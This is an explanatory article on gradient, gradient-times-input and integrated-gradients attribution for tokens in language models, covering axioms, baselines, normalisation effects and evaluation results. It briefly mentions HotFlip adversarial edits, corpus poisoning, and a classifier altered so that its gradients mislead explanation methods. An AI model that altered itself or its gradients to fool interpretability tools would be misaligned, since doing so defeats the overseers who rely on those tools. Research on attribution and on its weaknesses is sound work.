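# Gradient and Integrated-Gradient Attribution for Token Inputs in Language Models

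## How do gradient attribution and integrated gradients score the words of a text?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods that explain a single output of a neural network by giving each part of the input a score, called its attribution, for how much it contributed to that output. In a text, the parts are words or pieces of words, and the scores are usually shown by shading the high-scoring words. All of these methods use the gradient, the list of slopes that shows how fast the output rises or falls as each input number changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the best known of them, integrated gradients (IG), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG averages gradients over a series of inputs that leads from a neutral reference, the baseline, to the actual input.

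### From a text to one output number

A language model computes with numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often whole words but also pieces of rarer ones. Each token has an ID number, used only to look up a row in a large table. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers learned in training. In large models, $d$ is in the thousands. After this lookup, the network works only with vectors, one for each position in the text.

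Most current language models are decoder-only: they generate text one token at a time, each from everything before it. In the notation that Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues use in *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), the network turns the embeddings $x_1,\dots,x_T$ of a text into one final vector $y$, and computes its prediction from that:

$$y = f(x_1,\dots,x_T), \qquad z = Wy, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

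The matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so $z$ holds one raw score, a logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Much of the older evidence on attribution concerns classifiers built on BERT, a 2018 model that takes in a whole sentence at once. These classifiers output only a few logits, one per class, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

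Attribution methods explain a single number $F$, such as the logit of the token that the model is about to produce. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, also gives the slope of $F$ with respect to every coordinate of every embedding in one backward pass. For the token at position $t$, these slopes form a vector $g_t = \partial F/\partial x_t$ with $d$ entries. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to the embedding $x_t$ changes $F$ by approximately $g_t \cdot \delta$, which is each slope times the change in its coordinate, summed over the dimensions.

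### Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients

The simplest score for a token is the length of its gradient vector, $\|g_t\|$. Liu and colleagues prove that this length measures the largest change in $F$ that a nudge of a given tiny size at that position could cause. The score therefore ranks tokens by sensitivity, but it has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish tokens that raised the output from tokens that lowered it.

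Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the embedding's own value and adds up the products:

$$s_t = x_t \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} x_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}.$$

For an example embedding of $(2, -1)$ with a gradient of $(0.5, 0.3)$, the plain gradient score is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.58$, and gradient times input is $1.0 - 0.3 = 0.7$. Gradient times input comes from linear models, where a coefficient times its feature value is exactly what the feature adds to the prediction. *ABLE* (2026), which characterises language models by how their answers depend on the tokens of a question, uses it partly because it needs only one forward and backward pass per sample. In *ABLE*, $F$ is the log-probability of an answer option.

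Both scores depend on the slope at the input alone, and a slope can vanish where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as saturation, with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 as well, even though the move from 0 to 2 raised the output by 1. Something similar can happen with a review full of enthusiastic adjectives: once the classifier's probability is close to 1, a slight change to any one of them makes almost no difference, and all of them may score near zero.

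IG avoids the problem by collecting slopes along the whole way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. For coordinate $i$ of token $t$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $x$ stands for the embeddings of all the tokens in the text, so every token moves at once. The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the real text at $\alpha = 1$, and the vectors halfway between the two at $\alpha = 0.5$. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an IG of 1, which equals the full rise of the output.

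For a real network nobody can solve the integral exactly, so programs replace it with a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points, the steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,i} \approx (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,i}}.$$

With $m = 5$, the example has points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at two of them, so the sum is $2 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.8$. With 25 steps, the sum is 0.96. With a single step, the only point is the input itself, and if the baseline is zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey point out in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026).

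The exact IG scores must add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, which takes only two runs of the model to compute and provides a check on the number of steps. Delta is the gap between this difference and the sum of the scores the program produced; in the five-step example, its size is 0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%, and they advise adding steps when the totals disagree. Their machine-translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps because it was so strongly nonlinear.

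Sanyal and Ren measured the effect in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021), using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one-sentence film reviews. Delta fell from 8.1% at 10 steps to 3.4% at 30, 1.2% at 100 and 0.7% at 300. Over the same range, the log-odds score, a faithfulness measure described at the end of this section, stayed between −0.93 and −0.98 with no steady trend. Past a certain point, extra steps made the calculation more accurate but left the explanation about as good as before. Delta is also an incomplete check on the calculation, because errors on different tokens can cancel in the total.

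### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG from axioms, properties that any attribution method should have, because they distrusted the available experiments. When a test alters an input and the score drops, the cause may be a poor attribution method, a faulty model, or an altered input unlike anything in the training data. They found no test that could distinguish these causes.

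Completeness is the axiom behind the Delta check: attributions sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. For IG the proof takes two lines. Let $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output along the straight line. By the chain rule, $h'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all coordinates of the slope times $(x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})$, so

$$\sum_{t,i} \mathrm{IG}_{t,i} = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x').$$

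The 2017 paper stated this for any continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas showed in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) that this condition is too weak, and proved the result for functions of bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Because of completeness, the scores are in the same units as the model's output. If a logit rises from 1 at the baseline to 4 at the input, a token with a score of 1.5 accounts for half of the rise.

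Sensitivity requires that if the input and baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature receives a nonzero score. The saturation example shows that gradients violate this axiom. IG satisfies it because the factor $(x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})$ is zero for every unchanged feature, so by completeness the changed feature receives the whole difference in output. A companion axiom, sometimes called "dummy", requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.

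Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they compute the same output for every input, even if their layers are arranged differently. Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, so the plain gradient and IG both meet this requirement. Two other methods of the time, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, pass finite differences back through the layers instead of gradients. The chain rule does not hold for finite differences, and the 2017 paper gives an example of two equivalent networks that receive different scores under both methods. The paper also lists linearity as a desired property, meaning that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of theirs.

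The last axiom is symmetry. If swapping two features never changes the function's output, and the two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should receive equal scores.

In a language model, the "features" in these axioms are the coordinates of the embeddings. Completeness and sensitivity carry over to tokens when a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. Symmetry rarely applies, since two embedding dimensions are hardly ever exactly interchangeable in a trained network.

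### Other paths from baseline to input

The straight line is one route among infinitely many. A path $\gamma$ that starts at $x'$ and ends at $x$ defines its own attribution,

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\, d\alpha,$$

and the methods of this form are path methods. They all satisfy completeness, because the total depends only on the two endpoints. How the total divides among the features depends on the route. Lerma and Lucas give a picture of this for $F = x_1 x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$: the share of $x_1$ is the area under the path, and the share of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line gives one half to each. Along the curve $x_2 = x_1^2$ the shares are one third and two thirds. A path that first raises $x_1$ all the way and only then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ nothing. In each case the function and the endpoints are the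 same.

Why prefer the straight line? The 2017 paper offered two theorems, and later work had to repair both.

The first theorem held that path methods are the only ones to satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. It relied on a result from economics about sharing a project's cost among its users. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn pointed out that this result assumes a function that never decreases when an input increases, which is reasonable for costs but untrue of neural networks. They proved the theorem false as stated and corrected it by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if the output never decreases on the way from baseline to input. The only methods that satisfy all the axioms are those that use monotone paths, in which no coordinate reverses direction, and averages over such paths.

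One of these averages is the Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order. Its scores can differ sharply from IG's. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the line from baseline to input. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that a preference for either result seems "somewhat subjective".

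According to their second theorem, the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry, but Lerma and Lucas found a counterexample. The symmetry axiom applies only when two features start at equal values and end at equal values, so they built a path that is straight in those cases and curved in all others, which satisfies the axiom as worded. They called this path artificial and saw no reason to give up the straight line.

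Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) by also requiring that attributions stay the same when a feature is rescaled or shifted, as in converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Rescaling and shifting can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input that differs from it everywhere into all ones, so the path between them must be a stretched and shifted copy of the path from all zeros to all ones. All features start equal and end equal on that path, and symmetry requires them to stay equal throughout. The straight line is therefore the only single monotone path that meets both conditions. The added condition is easy to accept for embeddings because their dimensions have no natural units.

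None of these theorems determines which baseline to use. When Sarpong and Commey return to $x_1 x_2$ at $(1,1)$ and move the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the IG scores change from one half each to 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Both results are correct because each divides up the change in output from a different baseline.

### Where text breaks the recipe

Token IDs are labels, and the values between them have no meaning, so an ID cannot be varied gradually the way a pixel can be brightened from black to its actual value. If "good" were token 2,000 and "bad" token 3,000, token 2,500 might be "Tuesday" or a closing bracket. Because an ID is only a row index, it is also impossible to take a gradient with respect to it.

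The standard solution is to start one stage later, at the embeddings. The layers above can take a vector halfway between two embeddings as input, even if no token has that embedding. The baseline text needs as many positions as the real one so that each vector has a counterpart. For this reason, *XU-RS* (2026), which averages over many reference prompts, shortens longer references and pads shorter ones.

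The 2017 paper already used this approach in its two text experiments. One used a classifier that sorts questions about tables by the kind of answer they call for. IG highlighted "how many" in questions with numeric answers, as expected. It also exposed a flaw in the classifier, which treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In the other experiment, on a translation model, IG attributed the German output "morgen" mostly to the English "morning". These examples are encouraging, but they show that IG agrees with what a person would expect, and a method can do that without tracing what the model relied on.

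Moving to embeddings also leaves several decisions to the user that an image forces less sharply. Someone must choose the baseline, the path, the way to reduce $d$ numbers per token to one, the unit that receives a score (token, word or sentence), and the attribution target $F$. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, shows what a full set of answers looks like:

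| Choice | Setting in the study |
|---|---|
| Baseline | padding tokens in place of the user's text, a black image in place of the picture, the prompt template unchanged |
| Path | straight line, 8 steps |
| Reduction | signed sum over dimensions, then absolute values as shares of the total |
| Unit | tokens, then totals for text and for image |
| Target | logit of the predicted next token |

The study computed the scores at the model's first transformer block, but IG users can choose a different location. It used eight steps, well below the 20 to 300 originally recommended. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary left-to-right models never learn a token that means "nothing here", so any stand-in used as the baseline is a compromise.

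### Measures for comparing token scores

Researchers mostly compare one set of choices with another using erasure tests, which remove the highest-scored tokens, or keep only those, and measure how much the output changes. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined the most common versions in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. In the formulas below, $p(x)$ is the probability the model gives its original prediction, $r$ is the set of top-scored tokens, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without them.

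| Measure | Computation | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | $p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$: the drop after removing the top tokens | higher |
| Sufficiency | $p(x) - p(r)$: the drop when only the top tokens remain | lower |
| Log-odds | $\log\,[\,p(x^{\text{pad}})/p(x)\,]$, where $x^{\text{pad}}$ has padding in place of the top tokens | lower (more negative) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | average of comprehensiveness or sufficiency over several cut-offs | as for the measure averaged |

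Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability is 0.3 without the top-scored words and 0.8 with those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$ and sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$, both good results. If replacing the same words with padding tokens also gives 0.3, the log-odds score is $\log(0.3/0.9) \approx -1.1$.

The test results depend heavily on the number of tokens in $r$. Sanyal and Ren used the top 20%, while the area measure of DeYoung and colleagues averages over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. These tests are still used on decoder-only models such as Llama and Mistral. However, Huang and Chan note in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) that a text with whole tokens missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

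## What does a gradient at a token embedding mean when text cannot vary continuously?

A gradient describes how a model's output responds to a tiny change in an embedding, but no edit to a text makes a change that small. The smallest edit replaces one token with another, whose embedding can be far from the original. Each gradient score therefore estimates the effect of a particular change to the embedding. Common scores assume different changes, so they can differ greatly for the same token.

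### Swapping, zeroing and nudging a token

Let $e$ be the embedding of one token and $g$ the gradient of the output $F$ at that embedding. If another token with embedding $e'$ takes its place, the first-order estimate of the effect is

$$F(e') - F(e) \approx g \cdot (e' - e).$$

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used this swap estimate in *HotFlip*, which searches for small edits that make a text classifier err. The method is fast because the estimate for any new token is $g \cdot e'$ minus the fixed number $g \cdot e$, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every possible replacement at every position. Computing the exact effects would take a forward pass for each replacement. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) treats HotFlip as a link between attacking a model and explaining it, since the edits that would change the output most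 also show which tokens matter.

Gradient times input is the special case in which the zero vector replaces the token's embedding. The estimate becomes $F(0) - F(e) \approx -g \cdot e$, so a score of 0.7 means a predicted drop of 0.7 in the output. The zero vector is not normally any token's embedding, so no edit to the text makes this change either.

The length of the gradient $g$ measures sensitivity to a tiny change in the embedding along $g$, the direction in which such a change has the most effect. It does not involve replacing the token with another, and there may be no token in that direction.

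For a token with $e = (1, 2)$ and $g = (0.5, -0.25)$, the predictions are as follows.

| Change to the embedding | Calculation | Predicted change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector in its place | $-(0.5 \cdot 1 - 0.25 \cdot 2)$ | 0 |
| Swap to a token at $(2, 0)$ | $0.5 \cdot 1 - 0.25 \cdot (-2)$ | +1 |
| Swap to a token at $(0, 4)$ | $0.5 \cdot (-1) - 0.25 \cdot 2$ | −1 |
| Most effective nudge of length 0.1 | $0.1 \cdot \sqrt{0.3125} \approx 0.1 \cdot 0.56$ | 0.056 up or down |

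This token is irrelevant according to gradient times input, but according to the swap estimates it matters a good deal, and the sign of its effect depends on which token replaces it. These results are consistent because they describe different changes to the input, but a reader who sees only one of them in a heatmap has to guess which change the colours refer to.

### Why real swaps depart from the estimate

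The token at $(2, 0)$ is about 2.24 units away from $(1, 2)$, and the swap estimate assumes that the slope at the start holds over the whole distance. If $F$ is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the missing term:

$$F(e + \delta) = F(e) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point between $e$ and $e + \delta$. It describes curvature, or how quickly the slopes change. Suppose the curvature in the example is −0.4 in every direction. For a nudge of length 0.1, the extra term is −0.002, which is small beside 0.056. For the swap to $(2, 0)$, the squared distance is 5 and the extra term is −1, which cancels the whole predicted rise. Because the error grows with the square of the distance, a slope that is very accurate for small nudges can be useless for predicting the effect of a swap.

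Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, prove a version of this for masking several tokens at once. Let $\Delta X$ be the embeddings of the real text minus those of the masked text. Using the gradient at the masked text to predict the effect of restoring the tokens gives an error of exactly $\tfrac{1}{2}\,|\Delta X^{\top} H \Delta X|$, where $H$ is the Hessian. This error is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of $\Delta X$.

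Their lemma also includes a lower bound on the error, which is large whenever every eigenvalue of $H$ is far from zero. This bound holds only if the eigenvalues all have the same sign. If the signs differ, strong curvature can still produce a large error but doesn't guarantee one. For example, with eigenvalues of 1 and −1 and $\Delta X = (1, 1)$, the upward and downward curvature cancel and the error is zero.

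Another concern is that models are trained only on the embeddings of actual tokens, so training doesn't directly control their output between those embeddings. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) tested models on blends of two token embeddings. The models treated a blend of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, and whether that animal meowed depended on where the blend lay between the two. Blends of logical operators behaved like fuzzy operators, with truth values between true and false. These results are some evidence against the idea that models produce nonsense between embeddings, at least for related words. The swap estimate can still be wrong, because the answer about meowing has to change somewhere between "cats" and "dogs", and the slope at "cats" may not indicate where or by how much.

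In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024), the best swap ranked first by gradient 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. The gradient estimate is therefore accurate enough to shortlist swaps for testing with real forward passes, but too unreliable to predict the effect of a single swap.

### What HETA adds

Pramanik and colleagues developed HETA for decoder-only models because of such errors. It gives token $i$ the score

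$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i).$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that attention carries to the prediction position. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token shifts the next-token probabilities. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives at the token's embedding. The full Hessian has a row for every embedding coordinate in the text, which makes it far too large to compute, so HETA estimates $S_i$ by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors of plus and minus ones. The standard setting weights $S_i$ and $I_i$ equally.

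The formula for the Hessian term contains no first derivative, so the term does not correct a gradient, despite its name. All its parts are positive or zero, so it can't distinguish tokens that raised the output from tokens that lowered it.

The curvature term also fails on the paper's own motivating example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the point $(0, 0)$. The gradient there is zero, although moving to $(2.1, 0)$ would raise the output from 0 to 0.1. The curvature term misses this change because the second derivatives at $(0, 0)$ are also zero. Of HETA's components, only the masking term could detect this kind of influence, because it measures the effect of a finite change.

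HETA's reported gains are large. The main measure, Soft-NC, perturbs the input according to the attribution scores and measures how far the output distribution shifts; higher is better. On LongRA, a benchmark that places distracting sentences between related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo", HETA scored 10.3 with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, compared with 1.87 for IG and 2.05 for the best of nine comparison methods. With Llama-3.1 70B, it scored 9.9, compared with 0.13 for IG and 1.55 for the best competitor. The lead was smaller on WikiBio, a set of biographies, where HETA scored 3.80 with GPT-J and the runner-up scored 1.91.

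It is unclear how much of the lead comes from curvature. The masking term measures almost the same thing as Soft-NC, so it may account for much of the lead, although scores fell when Pramanik and colleagues removed any one component. The main comparisons also omit the plain gradient and gradient times input, the first-order scores whose error the lemma describes.

Another test used 2,000 paragraphs that join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. The score is the share of attribution on the relevant science tokens minus the share on the story. On GPT-J, HETA scored 4.80 and IG scored −0.34. But HETA's shares are never negative and add up to 1, so their difference can't exceed 1. The 4.80 doesn't fit the stated definition, and it is unclear what the differences between the methods' scores mean.

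### Why normalisation layers cancel gradient times input

Curvature can in principle be mild. Transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, also contain a component that undermines gradient times input by design. Before each block of computation, a normalisation layer rescales the vector at every position to a standard size. The version in many recent models, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the coordinates:

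$$y = \frac{x}{\sqrt{r^2 + \varepsilon}}, \qquad r^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k^2.$$

Learned weights then multiply the coordinates of $y$. The constant $\varepsilon$ only prevents division by zero, and a typical value is $10^{-6}$. Doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and $r$, so $y$ stays practically the same. Any function $F$ that depends on $x$ only through $y$ therefore satisfies $F(cx) = F(x)$ for every positive $c$, as long as $cx$ isn't minute. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

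$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = 0.$$

The left side is gradient times input, summed over the embedding. It is zero however strongly $F$ depends on the token.

The earlier example is a case of this. Let $F$ be 0.99 times the first coordinate after RMSNorm. At $e = (1, 2)$ the root mean square is 1.58, so $F$ is about 0.63, and its gradient is about $(0.50, -0.25)$. Replacing the embedding with the zero vector lowers $F$ to 0, although gradient times input is 0, which would mean no change. Swapping the embedding for $(2, 0)$ raises $F$ by 0.77, to 1.40. The gradient estimate for this swap is a rise of 1, which is somewhat too high but much more useful here than gradient times input.

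Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the exact version for LayerNorm, an older layer that subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by its standard deviation. The sum of gradient times input before the layer equals the sum after it, multiplied by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}.$$

For RMSNorm, the same calculation gives $\varepsilon/(\varepsilon + r^2)$. With a variance of 1 and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the layer leaves about one millionth of the total.

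In a whole model, the scores at the embeddings are not all zero, because each transformer block adds its result to an unnormalised copy of its input. Through this skip connection, the size of an embedding still matters relative to what the blocks add. Gradient times input picks up that relative size, which is a rather odd thing to measure if the aim is to find out what the token contributed. No skip connection bypasses the final normalisation before the logits, so gradient times input on the vector entering it sums to almost zero, whatever the logit.

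The same invariance affects a gradual move towards zero. For an embedding with a root mean square of 1, the output of RMSNorm keeps 99.995% of its length when the embedding shrinks to a tenth of its size, 99.5% at a hundredth, 71% at a thousandth, and 10% at a ten-thousandth. Nearly all of the change comes in the last hundredth of the path. The drop begins when the root mean square approaches $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so smaller embeddings reach it sooner.

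This causes a problem for IG when the baseline is zeros. With 20 even steps, the point nearest the baseline still has 5% of the embedding, and the first block receives practically the same input there as at full size. For the example function, all 20 gradients are nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the computed scores sum to almost 0 instead of 0.63. The problem would show up in delta. In a full model, skip connections reduce it, because the balance between the embedding and the blocks' additions changes before the embedding gets close to zero.

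### Changing the backward pass

Ali and colleagues responded by changing the backward pass. When computing attributions, they treat the divisor in LayerNorm as a constant, although it depends on the input. In the RMSNorm example, holding the divisor at 1.58 turns $F$ into the linear function $0.63\,x_1$. Its gradient is $(0.63, 0)$, so gradient times input gives 0.63 to the first coordinate and 0 to the second, and the total now equals the output.

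They also hold the attention weights constant. An attention head, which mixes information between positions, computes a weight for each earlier token and adds up the tokens' vectors using those weights. Because the weights also depend on the tokens, gradient times input counts some influence twice or cancels it. Holding the weights constant makes each head linear. In code, this takes a few calls that stop gradients from flowing through the divisor and the weights, followed by ordinary gradient times input.

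This conservative propagation belongs to layer-wise relevance propagation, whose guiding rule is that the contributions in each layer should add up to the logit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations applied such rules only inside the attention blocks, not to the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks between them.

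Ali and colleagues tested the idea by starting from a sentence of "unknown" tokens and restoring the real ones, highest-scored first. A good ranking should quickly raise the probability of the correct class, which gives a large area under the probability curve. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, the area was 0.847 for plain gradient times input and 0.664 for a random order. It was 0.855 with only the attention weights held constant, 0.907 with only the LayerNorm divisor held constant, and 0.908 with both. Holding the LayerNorm divisor constant therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement on this dataset, which fits the derivation. On classifying emotions in tweets, the two changes together raised the area from 0.652 to 0.750.

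*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rule for normalisation and gives a stronger justification for it. Expanding the layer around the actual input assigns almost all of the relevance to a constant term that belongs to no coordinate, while expanding it around zero leads to the constant divisor. The paper rejects constant attention weights because they give a token no credit for drawing attention to itself or to another token. Its rules also pass relevance through the weights, and they split relevance equally between any two quantities that are multiplied together.

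They evaluated the methods on Llama 2 7B by replacing tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measuring the area between the two resulting curves. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead used BERT and measured the correlation with leave-one-out scores, the actual change in the logit when one token is masked.

| Method | Llama 2 7B, film reviews (area) | Llama 2 7B, next word on Wikipedia (area) | BERT, film reviews (correlation with leave-one-out) |
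|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | – |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | – |
| IG | 1.23 | 4.05 | −0.05 |
| Conservative propagation | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.52 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.22 |

Both modified methods do better than IG in every comparison, but which of the two does best depends on the measure. On longer reviews, from the IMDB dataset, You et al. found almost no difference between them, with correlations of 0.26 for conservative propagation and 0.25 for AttnLRP.

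You et al. also found that the halving rule violates implementation invariance, because its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function. Take the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with the values 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the rule assigns 6, 6 and 12 to the three inputs. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, the rule assigns 12, 6 and 6. When they built two small attention networks that differed only in the order of multiplication, AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, while IG's scores were identical.

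The product also shows that scores cannot always both conserve the output, meaning add up to it, and match the effect of zeroing each input. Setting any one of the three factors to zero lowers the output by 24. Gradient times input matches this by assigning 24 to each factor, but the three effects total 72, so no method whose scores add up to 24 could report them all. Conserving scores divide the output among the inputs and need not predict what would happen without a token, so someone who wants that prediction may prefer scores that do not add up to the output.

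### The case for local sensitivity

Most of these objections concern what people infer from a gradient. The gradient itself is exact. It needs no baseline or path, and it is the same for any arrangement of layers that computes the same function. We can use it to determine whether a tiny change to the embedding at one position can move the output further than an equally tiny change at another. We would still have to test whether the tokens the output is most sensitive to are also the ones that matter when they are removed.

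Liu and colleagues compared attribution methods on six decoder-only models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 1 and 4 billion parameters. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and summarised the change in the log-probability of the correct next token as a score, where more negative is better. One dataset, LAMBADA, has passages whose last word depends on clues spread over many sentences, and the other has translations from German. On Llama 3.2 3B and LAMBADA, the score was −0.23 for random tokens, −0.69 for IG with 20 steps, −1.12 for gradient times input and −1.16 for gradient length. Across the twelve combinations of model and dataset, gradient length beat IG in seven and lost in five, and it always did far better than random tokens.

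These results seem to conflict with the near-random scores of gradient times input on Llama 2, but the studies used different tests as well as different models. Achtibat and colleagues' measure depends on the whole ranking, including the least relevant tokens, whereas Liu and colleagues removed only the top-ranked tokens. Gradient scores may identify a few important tokens well but order the rest poorly, though neither study tested this directly.

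Approximate scores can also be good enough to train on. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) took a reward model that grades each step of a mathematical solution and used the swap estimate, with a padding token as the replacement, to decide which tokens should receive more of a step's reward or penalty. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.8 on seven mathematics benchmarks after training with these token rewards, compared with 48.0 after training on final answers alone. Some of the gain may come from the step grades, which final-answer training doesn't use. Wu and colleagues describe the estimates as potentially noisy and limit their influence by also giving every token the step's reward. They got better results from the size of the estimate than from its sign, which suggests that the method is more reliable at identifying influential tokens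 than at determining the direction of their influence.

Even a correctly calculated gradient can mislead about which tokens matter. In one example, Liu and colleagues saw raised scores for the first tokens of a text, which they explained by attention sinks, the tendency of models to direct attention to the opening tokens regardless of content. A model can also be deliberately altered so that its gradients mislead. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) describes a sentiment classifier altered so that its largest gradients fell on stop words, such as "the" and "of". HotFlip then tried to replace all the stop words before the words the prediction depended on.

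## Which baseline should stand for missing text?

IG divides up the difference between the model's output on the real text and its output on the baseline. The scores therefore explain why the model gave this output rather than the baseline's output, and changing the baseline changes what they explain. For the review "a lovely film", scores computed with a baseline of zero vectors explain why the classifier is more positive about the review than about no text. If the baseline is "a dull film", only "lovely" can receive a nonzero score, because the other two words are the same at both ends of the path.

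A feature that matches the baseline gets no credit, however important it is. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model where, with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero gets no importance even though it would be fatal. In text, the problem arises when the baseline lies near the embedding of a real word. For example, a token with the embedding $(2, -1)$ and an average gradient of $(0.5, 0.3)$ along the path scores 0.7 with a zero baseline, but only 0.02 with a baseline at $(1.9, -0.9)$ and the same average gradient.

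### The near-zero rule and the zero vector

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the model's output is close to zero. The attributions then add up to roughly the output itself, and a reader can interpret them without thinking about the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues say the baseline should also contain no signal. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" becomes zero, but attributions from that baseline would partly reflect the alteration.

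The neutral output depends on the attribution target. In a classifier with a thousand classes, a probability near zero for any one class is unremarkable. In a two-class sentiment model, a near-zero probability of "positive" means that the model assigns nearly all the probability to "negative", and the neutral value is 0.5. For the logits of a language model, zero has no special meaning, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

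For text, the 2017 paper recommends the zero vector. No text corresponds to it, but training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least possible importance. This baseline is still in use. *DBR* (2025), a method for making text classifiers less biased, runs IG from all-zero embeddings to find the tokens that the classifiers use as shortcuts.

One weakness of the zero baseline is that moving an embedding towards zero does little to hide the word. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) points out that multiplying an embedding by a number such as 0.25 changes its length but not its direction, and normalisation layers largely remove differences in length. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that IG showed no discernible pattern on a question-answering example, and tentatively attributes this to the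 zero baseline.

### Padding, mask and unknown tokens

A baseline can instead consist of special tokens that the model already has. Padding tokens are a natural candidate for representing missing text because they fill out short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Models such as BERT also have a mask token, which hides words that the model must predict during training.

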